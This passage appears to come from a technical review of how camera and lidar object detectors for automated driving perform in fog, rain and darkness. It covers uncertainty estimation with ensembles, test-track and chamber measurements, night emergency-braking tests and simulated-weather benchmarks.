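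Background detail can also make detection harder. Panwar and colleagues trained and tested one detector in moderate fog and another in clear air, and the one in fog scored slightly higher, with an mAP50 of 0.716 against 0.692. They attribute this to the fog flattening the texture and colour behind the vehicles while leaving every annotated vehicle within visible range. The difference is small and comes from simulated images, so it is only weak evidence for this explanation.

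A further limit is the list of classes. A typical classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

A classifier that knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and whose class probabilities must add up to 1, has to split the probability for a deer among those three classes. Many detectors avoid this with a background class or a separate yes-or-no probability for each class. But training usually treats anything unannotated as background, so if deer appear in the training images without a box, the detector learns to output nothing for them. A detector trained only on Panwar and colleagues' dataset would learn to ignore pedestrians in the same way, because the dataset has annotations only for cars, vans and trucks.

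### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar input

Softmax compares the classes' scores with one another and does not measure how familiar the input is. With two classes whose scores differ by g, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−g)). A gap of 1 gives 73%, 3 gives 95%, and 10 gives more than 99.99%.

The gap between two scores can grow without limit in networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides its possible inputs into many regions and is linear within each one. An input that moves ever further from the training data in a fixed direction eventually stays within one region, where the gap usually grows in proportion to distance. The proof of arbitrarily high confidence that Willers and colleagues cite relies on this growth. Pixel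 values have a maximum, so a real image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the proof does not predict how confident a given camera network will be.

Unfamiliar input can also lower the confidence score. In Levy Birkental and colleagues' experiment, the detector trained in clear air made no confident correct detections at middle and higher fog levels. The remaining boxes still fitted the drones well, with an average IoU of about 0.75. A low score in fog may result from a weak signal or from a lack of fog in the training data, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

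### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose fog is so thick that a camera records the same image of a street whether or not a pedestrian is there. No network can tell the two cases apart. If a pedestrian is there in 30% of such cases, the best possible output is a probability of 0.3. This uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the input and remains however much the network learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, so better training can reduce it.

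De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, show why it matters whether an object is unfamiliar or hidden. A person or a better network may be able to identify an unfamiliar object that is clearly visible. When the object is hidden, having someone else look at the same picture doesn't help, and a new picture is needed. A car might get one from another sensor or by slowing down.

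A deep ensemble is a common way to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Engineers separately train several networks of the same design, each with different random starting values and a different order of training images. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer but may differ elsewhere, and their disagreement serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

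To put this in numbers, let p be the probability of "pedestrian". The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is zero when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when p is 0.5. For an ensemble, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

entropy of the mean prediction = mean entropy of the members + mutual information

The mean entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the prediction depends on which ensemble member made it. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

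| Probability of "pedestrian" from five members | Total | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| 0.5 from all five | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 from all five | 0.286 bit | 0.286 | 0 |

In the top row the mean probability is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Four members have an entropy of 0.469 bit each and the fifth has 1 bit, which averages to 0.575 and leaves 0.425 bit from disagreement. When all five members output 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement. A system that passed on only the mean would report 0.5 in both cases.

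If half the networks in an ensemble confidently predict one class and half confidently predict another, the formula gives almost no aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends reading such a result as high epistemic uncertainty, because conflicting predictions are poor evidence that the image is unambiguous.

### When every member makes the same mistake

If the object in the bottom row of the table is a pedestrian, all five members are wrong, and the ensemble gives almost no warning because disagreement reveals only errors that differ between members.

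Suppose a camera network has learned to judge distance from the usual size of cars, and an unusually small car is 30 metres away. Five members estimate 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 metres. Their spread is less than a metre, but their average is 10 metres too high. If the members share a bias b and otherwise vary independently with variance σ², the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/N

where N is the number of members. More members shrink only the second term, so a hundred of them would settle still more firmly on 40 metres.

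The members of an ensemble can share a bias because they use the same design and learn from the same images and labels. Their starting values may not be fully independent either, since developers often begin with a network already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, as in the fog experiments of Panwar and colleagues and of Levy Birkental and colleagues. Jiménez and colleagues point out that many methods vary the random elements of training but not the dataset, so these methods leave out the uncertainty that comes from having that particular dataset.

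The remedy depends on whether the network or its training data is too limited. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, a 2025 physics paper, an ensemble could not remove a bias that arose because its networks could represent too few functions, and only more expressive networks reduced it significantly. But enlarging a network does not add missing examples, such as kneeling pedestrians, to its training set. Training ensemble members on different datasets helps only if at least one dataset contains those examples.

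*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations, concludes that developers must test whether an ensemble's members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. For a detector, the worst case is an object that every member misses, because there are then no detections of it to compare.

### Does the split hold up in practice?

Jiménez and colleagues tested an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side, where the data contain almost no noise. The networks did not fit the oscillations. The ensemble estimated high aleatoric uncertainty and low epistemic uncertainty there, when the reverse was true. Each network had fitted its own systematic error as noise in the data.

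In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared the two estimates from twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the estimates was at least 0.78 for every method, including deep ensembles, so an image that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the formulas fail to separate the two.

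De Jong and colleagues dispute that inference. If the ambiguous photographs are also the rare ones, even perfect estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would correlate. The team therefore changed one source of uncertainty at a time. Cutting the training set to as little as 1% of its size should raise only epistemic uncertainty, and swapping labels at random should raise mainly aleatoric uncertainty. Ensembles with the entropy formula did best overall. On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch gave sound epistemic estimates, but its aleatoric estimates changed with the amount of training data. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro (2022) had already found aleatoric estimates unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs.

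Results from networks trained from scratch may not carry over to the usual detector, which is pretrained. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation between estimated epistemic uncertainty and actual aleatoric uncertainty of 0.312 for a model trained from scratch and 0.985 for a pretrained one. The pretrained model's epistemic estimate therefore tracked noise in the data almost entirely, rather than what the model had not learned.

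The formula itself causes part of the problem when the ensemble is small. Suppose four of five members are certain that an object is a pedestrian and the fifth gives a probability of 0.9. The mean is 0.98 and the total uncertainty is 0.141 bit. Although only one member differs from the rest, the formula assigns 0.094 bit to aleatoric uncertainty and 0.048 to epistemic. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, no other set of five predictions with the same total uncertainty has a larger epistemic part. With ten members, the largest possible epistemic part rises from a third of that total to about half.

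This limit matters most for confident networks, and larger networks tend to be more confident. Christensen and colleagues found that the epistemic share fell to about 20% in their largest networks, and they attribute part of the fall to this limit. A small epistemic share therefore does not show that a network has little left to learn.

### Separating lost signal from missing training

Fog is hard to assign to one type of uncertainty because it removes signal and also makes what remains look unlike images taken in clear air. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, analyse a car about to overtake a cyclist in rain and fog. They list as weaknesses the lidar's poorer performance in such weather and the network's lack of sufficient training data from these conditions. In their table of uncertainty sources, they class fog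 density as aleatoric, the quality of training as epistemic, and lidar performance as both.

The retraining test compares a clear-trained and a fog-trained detector of the same design on the same foggy images, which can separate the two effects. Both detectors receive the same signal, so missing signal cannot explain any accuracy that retraining recovers. The results below show how much retraining reduced the loss of accuracy in fog. The FogDrive rows report mAP50 from Panwar and colleagues, and the drone rows report the stricter mAP50:95 from Levy Birkental and colleagues.

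| Test | Clear-trained, clear air | Clear-trained, fog | Fog-trained, fog | Loss repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FogDrive, light fog | 0.692 | 0.561 | 0.693 | all |
| FogDrive, dense fog | 0.692 | 0.272 | 0.647 | 89% |
| Drones, β = 0.05 | 0.567 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 63% |
| Drones, β = 0.10 | 0.567 | 0.066 | 0.365 | 60% |
| Drones, β = 0.14 | 0.567 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 13% |

In light fog, the loss in vehicle detection is due entirely to the network's unfamiliarity with fog, but in the thickest fog of the drone test, retraining recovers little of the loss. The two studies' fog levels are not comparable because Levy Birkental and colleagues used each pixel's position in the image as a stand-in for its distance. They also trained a single detector for clear air and all ten fog levels, whereas Panwar and colleagues trained one for each level. Covering the full range lowered the single detector's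 score in clear air by 9%.

A larger network or better training might recover some of the unrepaired part, so that part is closer to an upper limit on how much signal the fog erased.

Haze-removal software provides a second check. Panwar and colleagues applied a 2009 method that needs no training data to the dense-fog images, then gave the results to the detector trained in clear air. The detector's score rose from 0.272 to 0.438. The software cannot recover what fog has erased, so it must have made the remaining signal easier for that detector to use. *A Task-Driven Evaluation* likewise finds that haze removal helps detectors trained on clear images, but it may not help those trained on fog.

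Adding more foggy training data eventually stops improving detection. In the dense fog studied by Panwar and colleagues, the lidar received almost no echoes from beyond 36 metres. Training two lidar-based detectors on 2.5 times as many foggy scenes slightly lowered their scores at that density. For cameras, *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports that detectors trained on light or moderate fog sometimes matched or beat those trained only on very heavy fog, perhaps because the heaviest fog leaves too little in the image to learn from.

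All these experiments used simulated fog, which probably makes retraining look more effective than it would be on the road. The standard fog formula reduces a distant car's contrast but adds no photon noise, so a simulated image can keep a faint outline that a real camera would lose. A network can also learn regular patterns in a simulator's fog that real fog lacks.

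## Measurements in rain and fog chambers and on test tracks

On a test track or in a fog chamber, engineers produce rain, fog or darkness physically instead of simulating it. They hold other conditions as constant as they can, so they can attribute changes in detection to the condition they are testing. If they also vary the rainfall rate, in millimetres per hour, or the light level, in lux, they can measure how detection changes with each.

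### Artificial rain on the Virginia Smart Roads

In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe SensorRainFall, a dataset they recorded on a test track in Virginia where towers spray artificial rain over more than 200 metres of road. A car with cameras, radar and lidar drove at 16 to 89 km/h near two targets, a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian. The team recorded them in clear daylight, daytime rain, night-time rain, and night-time rain under streetlights. They marked the targets by hand in about 1,230 camera images, taken from 4 to 250 metres away.

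The rain intensity in *Perception Characteristics Distance* is uncertain. The supplement gives two nominal intensities, 20 and 40 millimetres an hour, which the team checked with a laser instrument, but the main text gives 64 millimetres an hour for all the rainy runs. The results also group all rain into one category, so they can show that heavy rain shortens detection distance, but not how much shorter the distance is at 40 millimetres an hour than at 20.

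Even a correct rate would not fully describe the rain, because drop size also affects how much light the rain blocks. If the drops are half the diameter but the air holds the same amount of water, there are eight times as many drops, each with a quarter of the cross-section, and together they block twice as much light. Rain from a tower can therefore affect a camera differently from natural rain that falls at the same rate.

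The targets stood one lane to the side of the car's path for safety, and the dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry. The poncho gave the dummy a "halo" that made it easier to see, so the team left it on in the dry runs too to keep the comparison fair. The dummy may therefore have been detected from farther away than a person in an ordinary coat would be.

### Perception Characteristics Distance

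The usual detection scores ignore distance. Jiang and colleagues propose a measure in metres, the Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD), which they calculate in five steps:

1. For each image, take the detector's most confident box for the target and multiply its IoU by its confidence. An IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7 give a score y of 0.56.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the scores, which gives the mean score μ at each distance.
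3. Use a statistical test to find the distances at which the scatter of the scores around the curve changes. Between two such points, treat the standard deviation σ as constant.
4. Assume that the scores at each distance follow a normal distribution, and calculate the probability that a score exceeds a chosen quality threshold.
5. Take the greatest distance at which this probability is still above a second chosen threshold.

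In symbols:

PCD = max{x : P(y > y_thres) > p_thres}

Suppose a detector's mean score falls linearly from 0.6 at 60 metres to 0.5 at 80 metres, and the quality threshold is 0.5. If the engineers require a 50% probability of meeting the threshold, the PCD is 80 metres however much the scores vary. If they require 80%, the PCD is about 63 metres when the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, but about 46 metres when it is 0.2 (assuming the same linear trend at shorter distances). At the 80% requirement, a detector whose scores vary more therefore has a shorter PCD than a steadier one with the same mean.

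The result depends heavily on the two thresholds, so Jiang and colleagues also calculate an average PCD over many combinations of them. This average can rank detectors differently from average precision. For the saloon on a rainy night, the detector GLIP has an average PCD of 37 metres and an average precision (AP50) of 0.288. DyHead has a higher AP50 of 0.362 but an average PCD of only 22 metres, because its scores are lower and vary more.

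The definition has two weaknesses for safety work. It uses the greatest distance that passes, so a detector could fail at 30 metres, recover at 60 and still get a PCD of 60 metres. It also counts only the best box in each image, so it largely misses ghost detections.

### The distances found

The supplement lists the average PCD of five detectors, in metres, rounded here. The averages over the five are simple means.

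| Target and detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Saloon** | | | | |
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |
| Average | 80 | 61 | 23 | 29 |
| **Dummy pedestrian** | | | | |
| Deformable DETR | 25 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
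| Grounding DINO | 22 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| DyHead | 22 | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| YOLOX | 14 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| GLIP | 27 | 35 | 24 | 14 |
| Average | 22 | 19 | 12 | 7 |

For the saloon, daytime rain shortened the average distance by about a quarter, and darkness in the rain shortened the remaining distance by more than 60%. Darkness therefore did more harm than rain. But the study included no tests on dry nights, so it cannot show how much of the loss at night came from darkness alone and how much from its combination with rain, such as raindrops shining in the headlamps.

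Deformable DETR has the longest detection distance for the saloon on a clear day and the shortest on a rainy night, while GLIP moves from last to first. Both processed the same images, so the difference must lie in the networks and their training. This change in ranking also means that a test in good weather is a poor guide to which detector will perform best in bad weather.

Streetlights lengthened the distance for the saloon with four of the five detectors, but shortened it for the dummy with all five. The study does not explain this, and the effect may be specific to the set-up, which used one dummy, one poncho and one arrangement of lamps. GLIP's apparent improvement with the dummy in daytime rain may also be unreliable, because those images were taken from 153 metres away on average, compared with 108 in clear weather, so there were fewer close views for fitting the curve.

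Jiang and colleagues also tested five networks that trace an object's outline instead of drawing a box. Their average distances for the dummy ranged from 6 to 24 metres on a clear day, but were zero for all five networks on a rainy night.

None of the ten networks had extra training on the track's images. They are general-purpose networks, so their distances are not a measure of how a production car would perform. Training on images of rainy nights might recover part of the loss.

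### From detection distance to risk

A detection distance matters only in relation to the distance the car needs to stop. At a speed v, with a reaction time t and a deceleration a, that is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers 7 metres before it brakes and 16 while braking, 23 in all. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so from 100 km/h the car covers 14 metres before it brakes and 64 while braking, 78 in all. If it detects a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, it can stop with 27 metres to spare from 50 km/h, but from 100 km/h it is still travelling at about 66 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. The highest speed from which it could stop within 50 metres is about 78 km/h.

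Applied to the five-detector averages from the Virginia track, the same formula gives these highest safe speeds, rounded to the nearest 5 km/h:

| Condition | Saloon | Dummy pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 100 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Rainy day | 85 km/h | 45 km/h |
| Rainy night | 50 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Rainy night, streetlights | 55 km/h | 25 km/h |

These are not speed limits for any real car, because the averages mix low detection thresholds with high ones. A car that brakes on low thresholds would react earlier, though with more false alarms, and Jiang and colleagues recommend them for emergency braking because of the earlier reaction. Rain can also lengthen the stopping distance as well as shorten the detection distance, but the table generously assumes the same braking on wet roads as on dry ones. If rain reduced the deceleration to 4 m/s², the stopping distance would grow from 23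 to 31 metres at 50 km/h and would reach 110 metres at 100 km/h.

### Fog in a chamber

Wind disperses artificial fog outdoors, so researchers usually make it in a closed hall, where they can measure its density while testing a sensor on targets at known distances. Li and colleagues took their 2020 lidar measurements in a chamber belonging to the French institute Cerema. They varied the density and type of fog and used the results to predict the lowest visibility at which the type of lidar they tested could still measure the distance to a target.

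Chambers are short, but the loss of light depends only on the product of fog density and distance. Fog weakens a lidar echo from 10 metres away at 10 metres' visibility by the same factor as an echo from 50 metres away at 50 metres' visibility. Researchers can therefore test the attenuation law over a wide range in a small chamber.

It is less suited to testing a detector. Even without fog, a pedestrian at 10 metres returns a lidar echo 25 times stronger than one at 50 metres, receives about 25 times as many lidar pulses, and appears five times as tall in a camera image. A network that detects a pedestrian in the chamber may therefore miss one on the road, even though the fog removes the same share of the light in both places.

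### Emergency braking at night

Tests of complete cars measure whether detection comes early enough to prevent a collision. When the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars in 2019, none gave a warning or braked for a dummy in any of 16 night runs. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports the first night ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers. Four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit.

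AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeats the 2019 night test with newer versions of the same four cars. Each drove at 40 km/h on dry asphalt while an adult dummy crossed its path at 5 km/h. At night the cars used low beams, and there was no street lighting. A driver released the accelerator within half a second of a warning but did not brake or steer. AAA also ran the test by day and with the dummy in high-visibility clothing. The clothing was a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy.

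| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

When the dummy wore ordinary clothing at night, the cars avoided 60% of collisions, compared with none in 2019. Darkness still shortened the distance at which the Accord reacted. By day it warned the driver 17 to 18 metres before the dummy and stopped every time. At night it gave no warning in two runs and warned at 7 to 11 metres in the other three. Stopping from 40 km/h takes just over 6 metres under full braking at about 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The Accord stopped about a metre short when it began to brake at 8.9 metres, but hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h when it began at 5.9 metres.

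Five runs are too few to establish a low failure rate, even for the Camry, which avoided the dummy every time. A car that hits the dummy 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five runs. The evidence for improvement since 2019 is much stronger: 12 successes in 20 runs, up from none in 16.

### Reflective clothing

The totals for high-visibility clothing at night, 13 against 12, combine opposite changes in different cars. The Malibu did better with high-visibility clothing than with ordinary clothing, while the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any run. With five runs each, the Accord's result could be partly chance, but an independent test of another Honda makes that less likely.

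IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of three 2023 car models, also at 40 km/h, with the dummy in four outfits and under three levels of road lighting. The percentages are the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy, with low beams on.

| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White |
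|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped completely in all but one run, in which it slowed by 82%. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%.

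The experiment varied the lighting, and more light did not always help. For the dummy in black, both cars' speed reduction grew with the lighting, as the physics of photon noise would suggest. High beams also helped, raising the Honda's reduction on an unlit road from zero to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. For the dummy in white, the Honda did worse at 20 lux than at 10. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, neither car slowed under any lighting.

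The strips send the headlamps' light back towards the car, so too little light can hardly be why the two systems struggled there. IIHS does not know the cause. The strips might saturate parts of the image, which would be sensor degradation, or the network might not recognise a few bright bands as a person, which would be limited network capacity. In AAA's test, the Accord detected the high-visibility clothing by day in all five runs, at nearly the same distances as ordinary clothing. The fluorescent colours alone were therefore not the problem, and the reflective material lit by headlamps is the likelier cause. The Forester's results show that a car already on sale could handle the same outfits.

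### Water on the windscreen

In AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), engineers tested emergency braking on a track, simulating moderate to heavy rain with a tank, a pump and a nozzle that sprayed each car's windscreen. According to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International, cars driven towards a stopped vehicle hit it in 17% of runs at 40 km/h and 33% at 56 km/h. Lane-keeping systems let the cars leave their lanes in 69% of runs.

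Autonomous Vehicle International, another trade magazine, notes that the water did not reach the road or the tyres, so poor grip cannot explain the collisions. This makes the test a fairly clean measure of the effect of water in front of a windscreen camera. But it leaves out spray, wet reflections and rain along the line of sight, and a radar in the car's grille would have stayed dry. The rise from 17% to 33% does not necessarily mean that detection got worse with speed. Braking from 56 km/h takes about twice the distance of braking from 40 km/h, so the same detection distance would lead to more collisions. When the engineers instead stamped the windscreen with a mixture of insects, dirt and water, overall performance did not suffer.

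### Testing the sensors apart from the braking software

A car that hits a dummy may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and braked too late. Manufacturers don't publish their software, so it is often impossible to tell which from the outcome alone. In AAA's daytime test with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned the driver 24 to 27 metres from the dummy in every run, so it had clearly detected something. But it never applied the automatic brakes, and slowed only because its electric motor brakes the car when the driver releases the accelerator. It missed the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs and hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. The two collisions therefore seem to reflect the car's braking decisions more than a failure to detect the dummy.

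In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recording the sensors' output before any braking software acts on it. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, has added variations to its 2026 tests, such as darkness, clutter and changes in a target's speed or heading. The team fitted a production radar and a production camera with built-in detection software to a saloon, drove it towards target cars, and compared each measured position with a satellite-based reference accurate to 2 centimetres.

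In darkness, the camera detected the target much less often and misjudged its distance and speed more, while the radar was hardly affected, as expected from the physics. Yet cars that carry a radar still hit dummies at night. Their software probably waits for the camera to confirm a pedestrian, because braking for every radar echo would cause many false stops. Track tests of closed systems cannot confirm this explanation.

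Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without more accurate sensors. This is plausible for small changes in a target's speed or heading, which had limited effects, but less so for darkness, in which their camera performed much worse. They did not test rain or fog, which Euro NCAP generally assesses with data from public roads, but they expect both to have a significant effect.

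They also left out changes in the appearance of targets. Detectors learn from real people and cars, and a standard dummy has the right shape and reflectivity to be recognized as a person. Once engineers alter the dummy, the detector may no longer recognize it, so a failure may be caused by the dummy and not indicate a danger on the road. The tests of reflective clothing may have the same problem. The Accord's daytime runs make this less likely, because the car recognized the same dummy in the same clothes, but only tests with real people in such clothing could rule it out.

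## Detector tests on simulated and recorded bad weather and night driving

A track test usually involves one or two targets and a short stretch of road. To test detectors on thousands of objects in ordinary traffic, researchers use datasets of sensor recordings in which the objects are annotated. Some add simulated weather to recordings from clear days, so that only the weather changes. Others use recordings made in real bad weather, in which the streets and traffic also differ from those in clear-day recordings. The results conflict for fog and, to some extent, for darkness.

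### How researchers add weather to clear data

The standard fog formula requires the distance to what each pixel shows, because fog hides distant objects most. A driving simulator has these distances, and a lidar can supply many of them for a real scene. A program that edits ordinary photographs must estimate them or add fog regardless of distance. Such programs typically simulate rain by drawing streaks across the picture and dimming or blurring it. They simulate darkness by scaling down the pixel values.

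A detector can do well on daylight images darkened by software but badly at night, because scaling down the pixel values leaves out the extra photon noise of a real night. In the earlier example of a coat slightly darker than the road, cutting the light to a tenth reduces the difference in brightness between them from about seven times the noise to about twice. Dividing the daylight image by ten shrinks the noise along with the signal, so the difference stays at about seven times the noise until rounding to whole pixel values erases it.

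Researchers simulate bad weather for lidar by altering the point cloud. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) uses a program called LISA, which takes a point cloud from clear weather and a rainfall rate in millimetres an hour. LISA randomly selects which points to delete, how much error to add to the measured distances, and where to insert false reflections from raindrops.

A simulator can also render the whole scene with the weather in it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) does this with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with settings for cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun. Its rain setting adds falling drops, puddles and droplets on the camera.

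CARLA and most photo-editing programs give the strength of fog or rain as a percentage, and "60% fog" does not correspond to any stated visibility in metres. Researchers therefore cannot directly compare detector results at these settings with the attenuation formulas or with fog-chamber tests.

### Raising the strength until detection fails

Benchmarks of this kind date from 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich published one for image classifiers and Michaelis and colleagues published one for detectors in driving scenes. Both applied noise, blur and weather effects at a few fixed strengths. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) instead raise the strength in steps of 2.5% until the detector fails. They then average the strength at the first failure over 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from the COCO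 collection.

The table gives the average strength at first failure for two generations of YOLO, a family of fast detectors. A higher number means the detector tolerated more of the effect.

| Simulated effect | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Excess brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
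| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |

Both detectors tolerated nearly complete darkness, which is expected if the darkening adds no noise. The order of the other effects depends on how the software scales each one. In the snow test, every detector's confidence fell sharply at the first 2.5% step, then partly recovered as the snow grew heavier. Real snowfall is unlikely to produce this pattern, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software. The low tolerance for snow may therefore come largely from how the program draws it.

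The definition of failure also makes the test lenient. Pettersen and Zhu compare each result with the detector's own output on the unaltered photograph, and only for the best-recognised object. If a detector finds a large car nearby but misses a pedestrian behind it, the test evaluates only the car.

An older two-stage detector, Faster R-CNN, did best, with an average first failure at 71.9% over the seven effects and about 70% in fog. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on the detector becomes dangerous above 70%. That limit is too high for safety work, because an average first failure at 70% means many images fail earlier. Another detector, Detectron2, had failure points in fog with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If Faster R-CNN's failure points had the same spread and were normally distributed around 70%, about one image in five would fail before the fog reached 50%.

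A second experiment tested detectors that a student racing team had built to find traffic cones. Additional training, which included simulated bad weather, raised the average tolerance from 83.9% to 89.6%. Most of the gain came from brightness and sun flare, while tolerance for snow fell from 72.4% to at most 69.7%. Further training, including some on real bad-weather images, did not raise the average again.

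### A stop sign in CARLA

Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drove a simulated car at 48 km/h towards a stop sign. They ran five detectors, all trained on COCO photographs, on its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. At each distance, they set any confidence score below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five scores. They counted a run as safe if the average had reached 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed at or above 0.75 afterwards.

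The first set of 972 runs (3⁵ × 4) combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, from none to heavy. Fog density and sun height affected the detectors most. The lowest sun position was 10° below the horizon, so "low sun" here means night more than glare.

Vassilev and colleagues chose these two factors partly by the standard deviation of the predictions. Like the disagreement in a deep ensemble, the standard deviation stays low when every detector misses the sign, so they treat a low average with a low standard deviation as indicating that the whole group failed.

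In individual runs, detection can come very late. In one run, the team changed the sign's colour, texture and contrast, and the average at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in clear weather under a high sun. In another, with the altered sign, 71% fog and the sun only 10° above the horizon, the average was about 0.02 at that distance and reached 0.75 only 11 to 12 metres from the sign. A car at 48 km/h travels more than 13 metres in a second, so with a one-second reaction time it would pass the sign before it began to brake. The sun's height also differed between these runs, so fog may not account for the whole difference.

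Detection also failed in clear weather. On a clear day, with an ambulance partly hiding an ordinary sign, the average score was still near zero at the stopping distance and stayed below 0.75 until the car was less than 14 metres away. At night in heavy rain, with the same obstruction, the average rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, and then passed 0.75. A planner that received such scores might start to brake and then stop braking.

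The test was lenient in rain because the team used the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres in every run. The team's formula gives about 51 metres on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

To check the simulation, Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign. At 40 km/h, none of the five detectors had found the sign by the stopping distance of 19 metres. However, a person was standing in front of the sign, and the test compared real and simulated obstruction, not weather. The fog and night results therefore come only from CARLA. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that its weather effects are simplified and that its images lack the motion blur of a real camera. They also tested only stop signs, whose shape and colour hardly vary, so the distances do not apply to pedestrians.

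### Simulated rain in lidar data

Delecki and colleagues tested a system that combined a detector, a tracker that links boxes from successive frames, and a program that predicts where each vehicle will go. They added rain to 123 clear-weather scenes, each 20 seconds long, from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives recorded with a 32-beam lidar. They counted a failure if the system lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or predicted a final position more than 15 metres from the true one.

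Randomly drawn rain of 20 to 40 millimetres an hour caused a failure in about 25% of the scenes, and rain of 5 to 15 millimetres an hour in about 22%. A search algorithm that looked for likely sequences of disturbances leading to a failure found one in 51% of the scenes with the heavier rain and 32% with the lighter rain. A system can therefore pass a random test in a scene where equally heavy rain, with its drops in other places, would make it fail. The search percentages are not failure rates for the road, because the algorithm deliberately selects harmful draws.

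In a simpler experiment, the algorithm removed just 15 points from the front of one car. The detector then got the car's heading wrong by almost 180°, and the system predicted that the car would drive the other way. A test that counts only missed objects could have passed the detector, because it still detected the car.

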